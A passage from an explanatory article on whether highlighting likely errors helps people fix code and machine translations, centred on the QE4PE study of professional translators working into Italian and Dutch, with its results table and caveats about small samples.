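Even good highlights can lead people to stop too soon. Deleting the stray "0" was enough to pass the tests provided, but left a rarer bug. Three of the nine people who saw the "0" highlighted submitted code with this bug, about the same share as in the other groups. They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the two people who made the same mistake without highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight was responsible.

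### Marking translations

Translators provide a harder test, because they already read every sentence. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professionals correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Three translators in each language worked without highlights, and three used each of these kinds:

- Highlights from XCOMET, a program trained on translation errors that people had marked.
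- Highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its word probabilities varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network.
- Highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, as an approximate upper limit on quality.

The researchers scored the two automatic methods against the earlier translators' changes using average precision. This is the share of marked words that need changing, averaged over many cut-offs. They also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and reversed meanings. Other translators later counted the errors left in a sample of the text.

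| Highlights | Average precision (Italian / Dutch) | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch | Planted errors marked | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98 | 101 | – | 44% |
| XCOMET | 0.16 / 0.19 | 99 | 134 | 62% | 60% |
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.23 / 0.31 | 119 | 84 | 100% | 60% |
| Earlier translators' changes | – | 44 | 120 | 65% | 63% |

People given the signal with the better offline score didn't consistently produce better translations. The model's own uncertainty had higher average precision than XCOMET in both languages, but its users left more errors than XCOMET's users in Italian and fewer in Dutch. People shown highlights from earlier translators left by far the fewest errors in Italian, but in Dutch they left more than people with no highlights.

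Each count comes from three translators, so these reversals may reflect the individuals more than the highlights. The two automatic methods were also closer than they appear in the table. On a related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, they tied at 0.23 in Italian and scored 0.31 and 0.28 in Dutch.

The planted errors give clearer evidence, because every translator faced the same 13 clear mistakes. All three groups with highlights fixed more of them than the group without highlights. But the method that marked every planted error led to no more corrections than XCOMET, which marked 62% of them, and translators who used it still left 40% of the planted errors in place. No group saw random highlights, so part of the benefit may have come from being prompted to read more carefully.

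Translators may have overlooked real errors because so many highlights seemed unnecessary. In Italian, people working without highlights changed only 18% of the characters covered by the earlier translators' marks, and in Dutch, 28%. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although results for planted errors suggest they had.

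Sarti and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may not be enough to make highlights useful to professionals. The coding experiment suggests otherwise, but it compared a nearly useless signal with something close to an answer key. The two automatic highlighting methods in the translation study were much more alike, so any difference in their usefulness would have been hard to detect with so few participants.

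The effort of checking may matter too. A programmer can run the tests to see whether a change worked. A translator may have to look up a highlighted medical term, but can fix a clumsy phrase in a social media post more quickly. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same translators with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with highlights on medical texts, some taking up to twice as long, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts.
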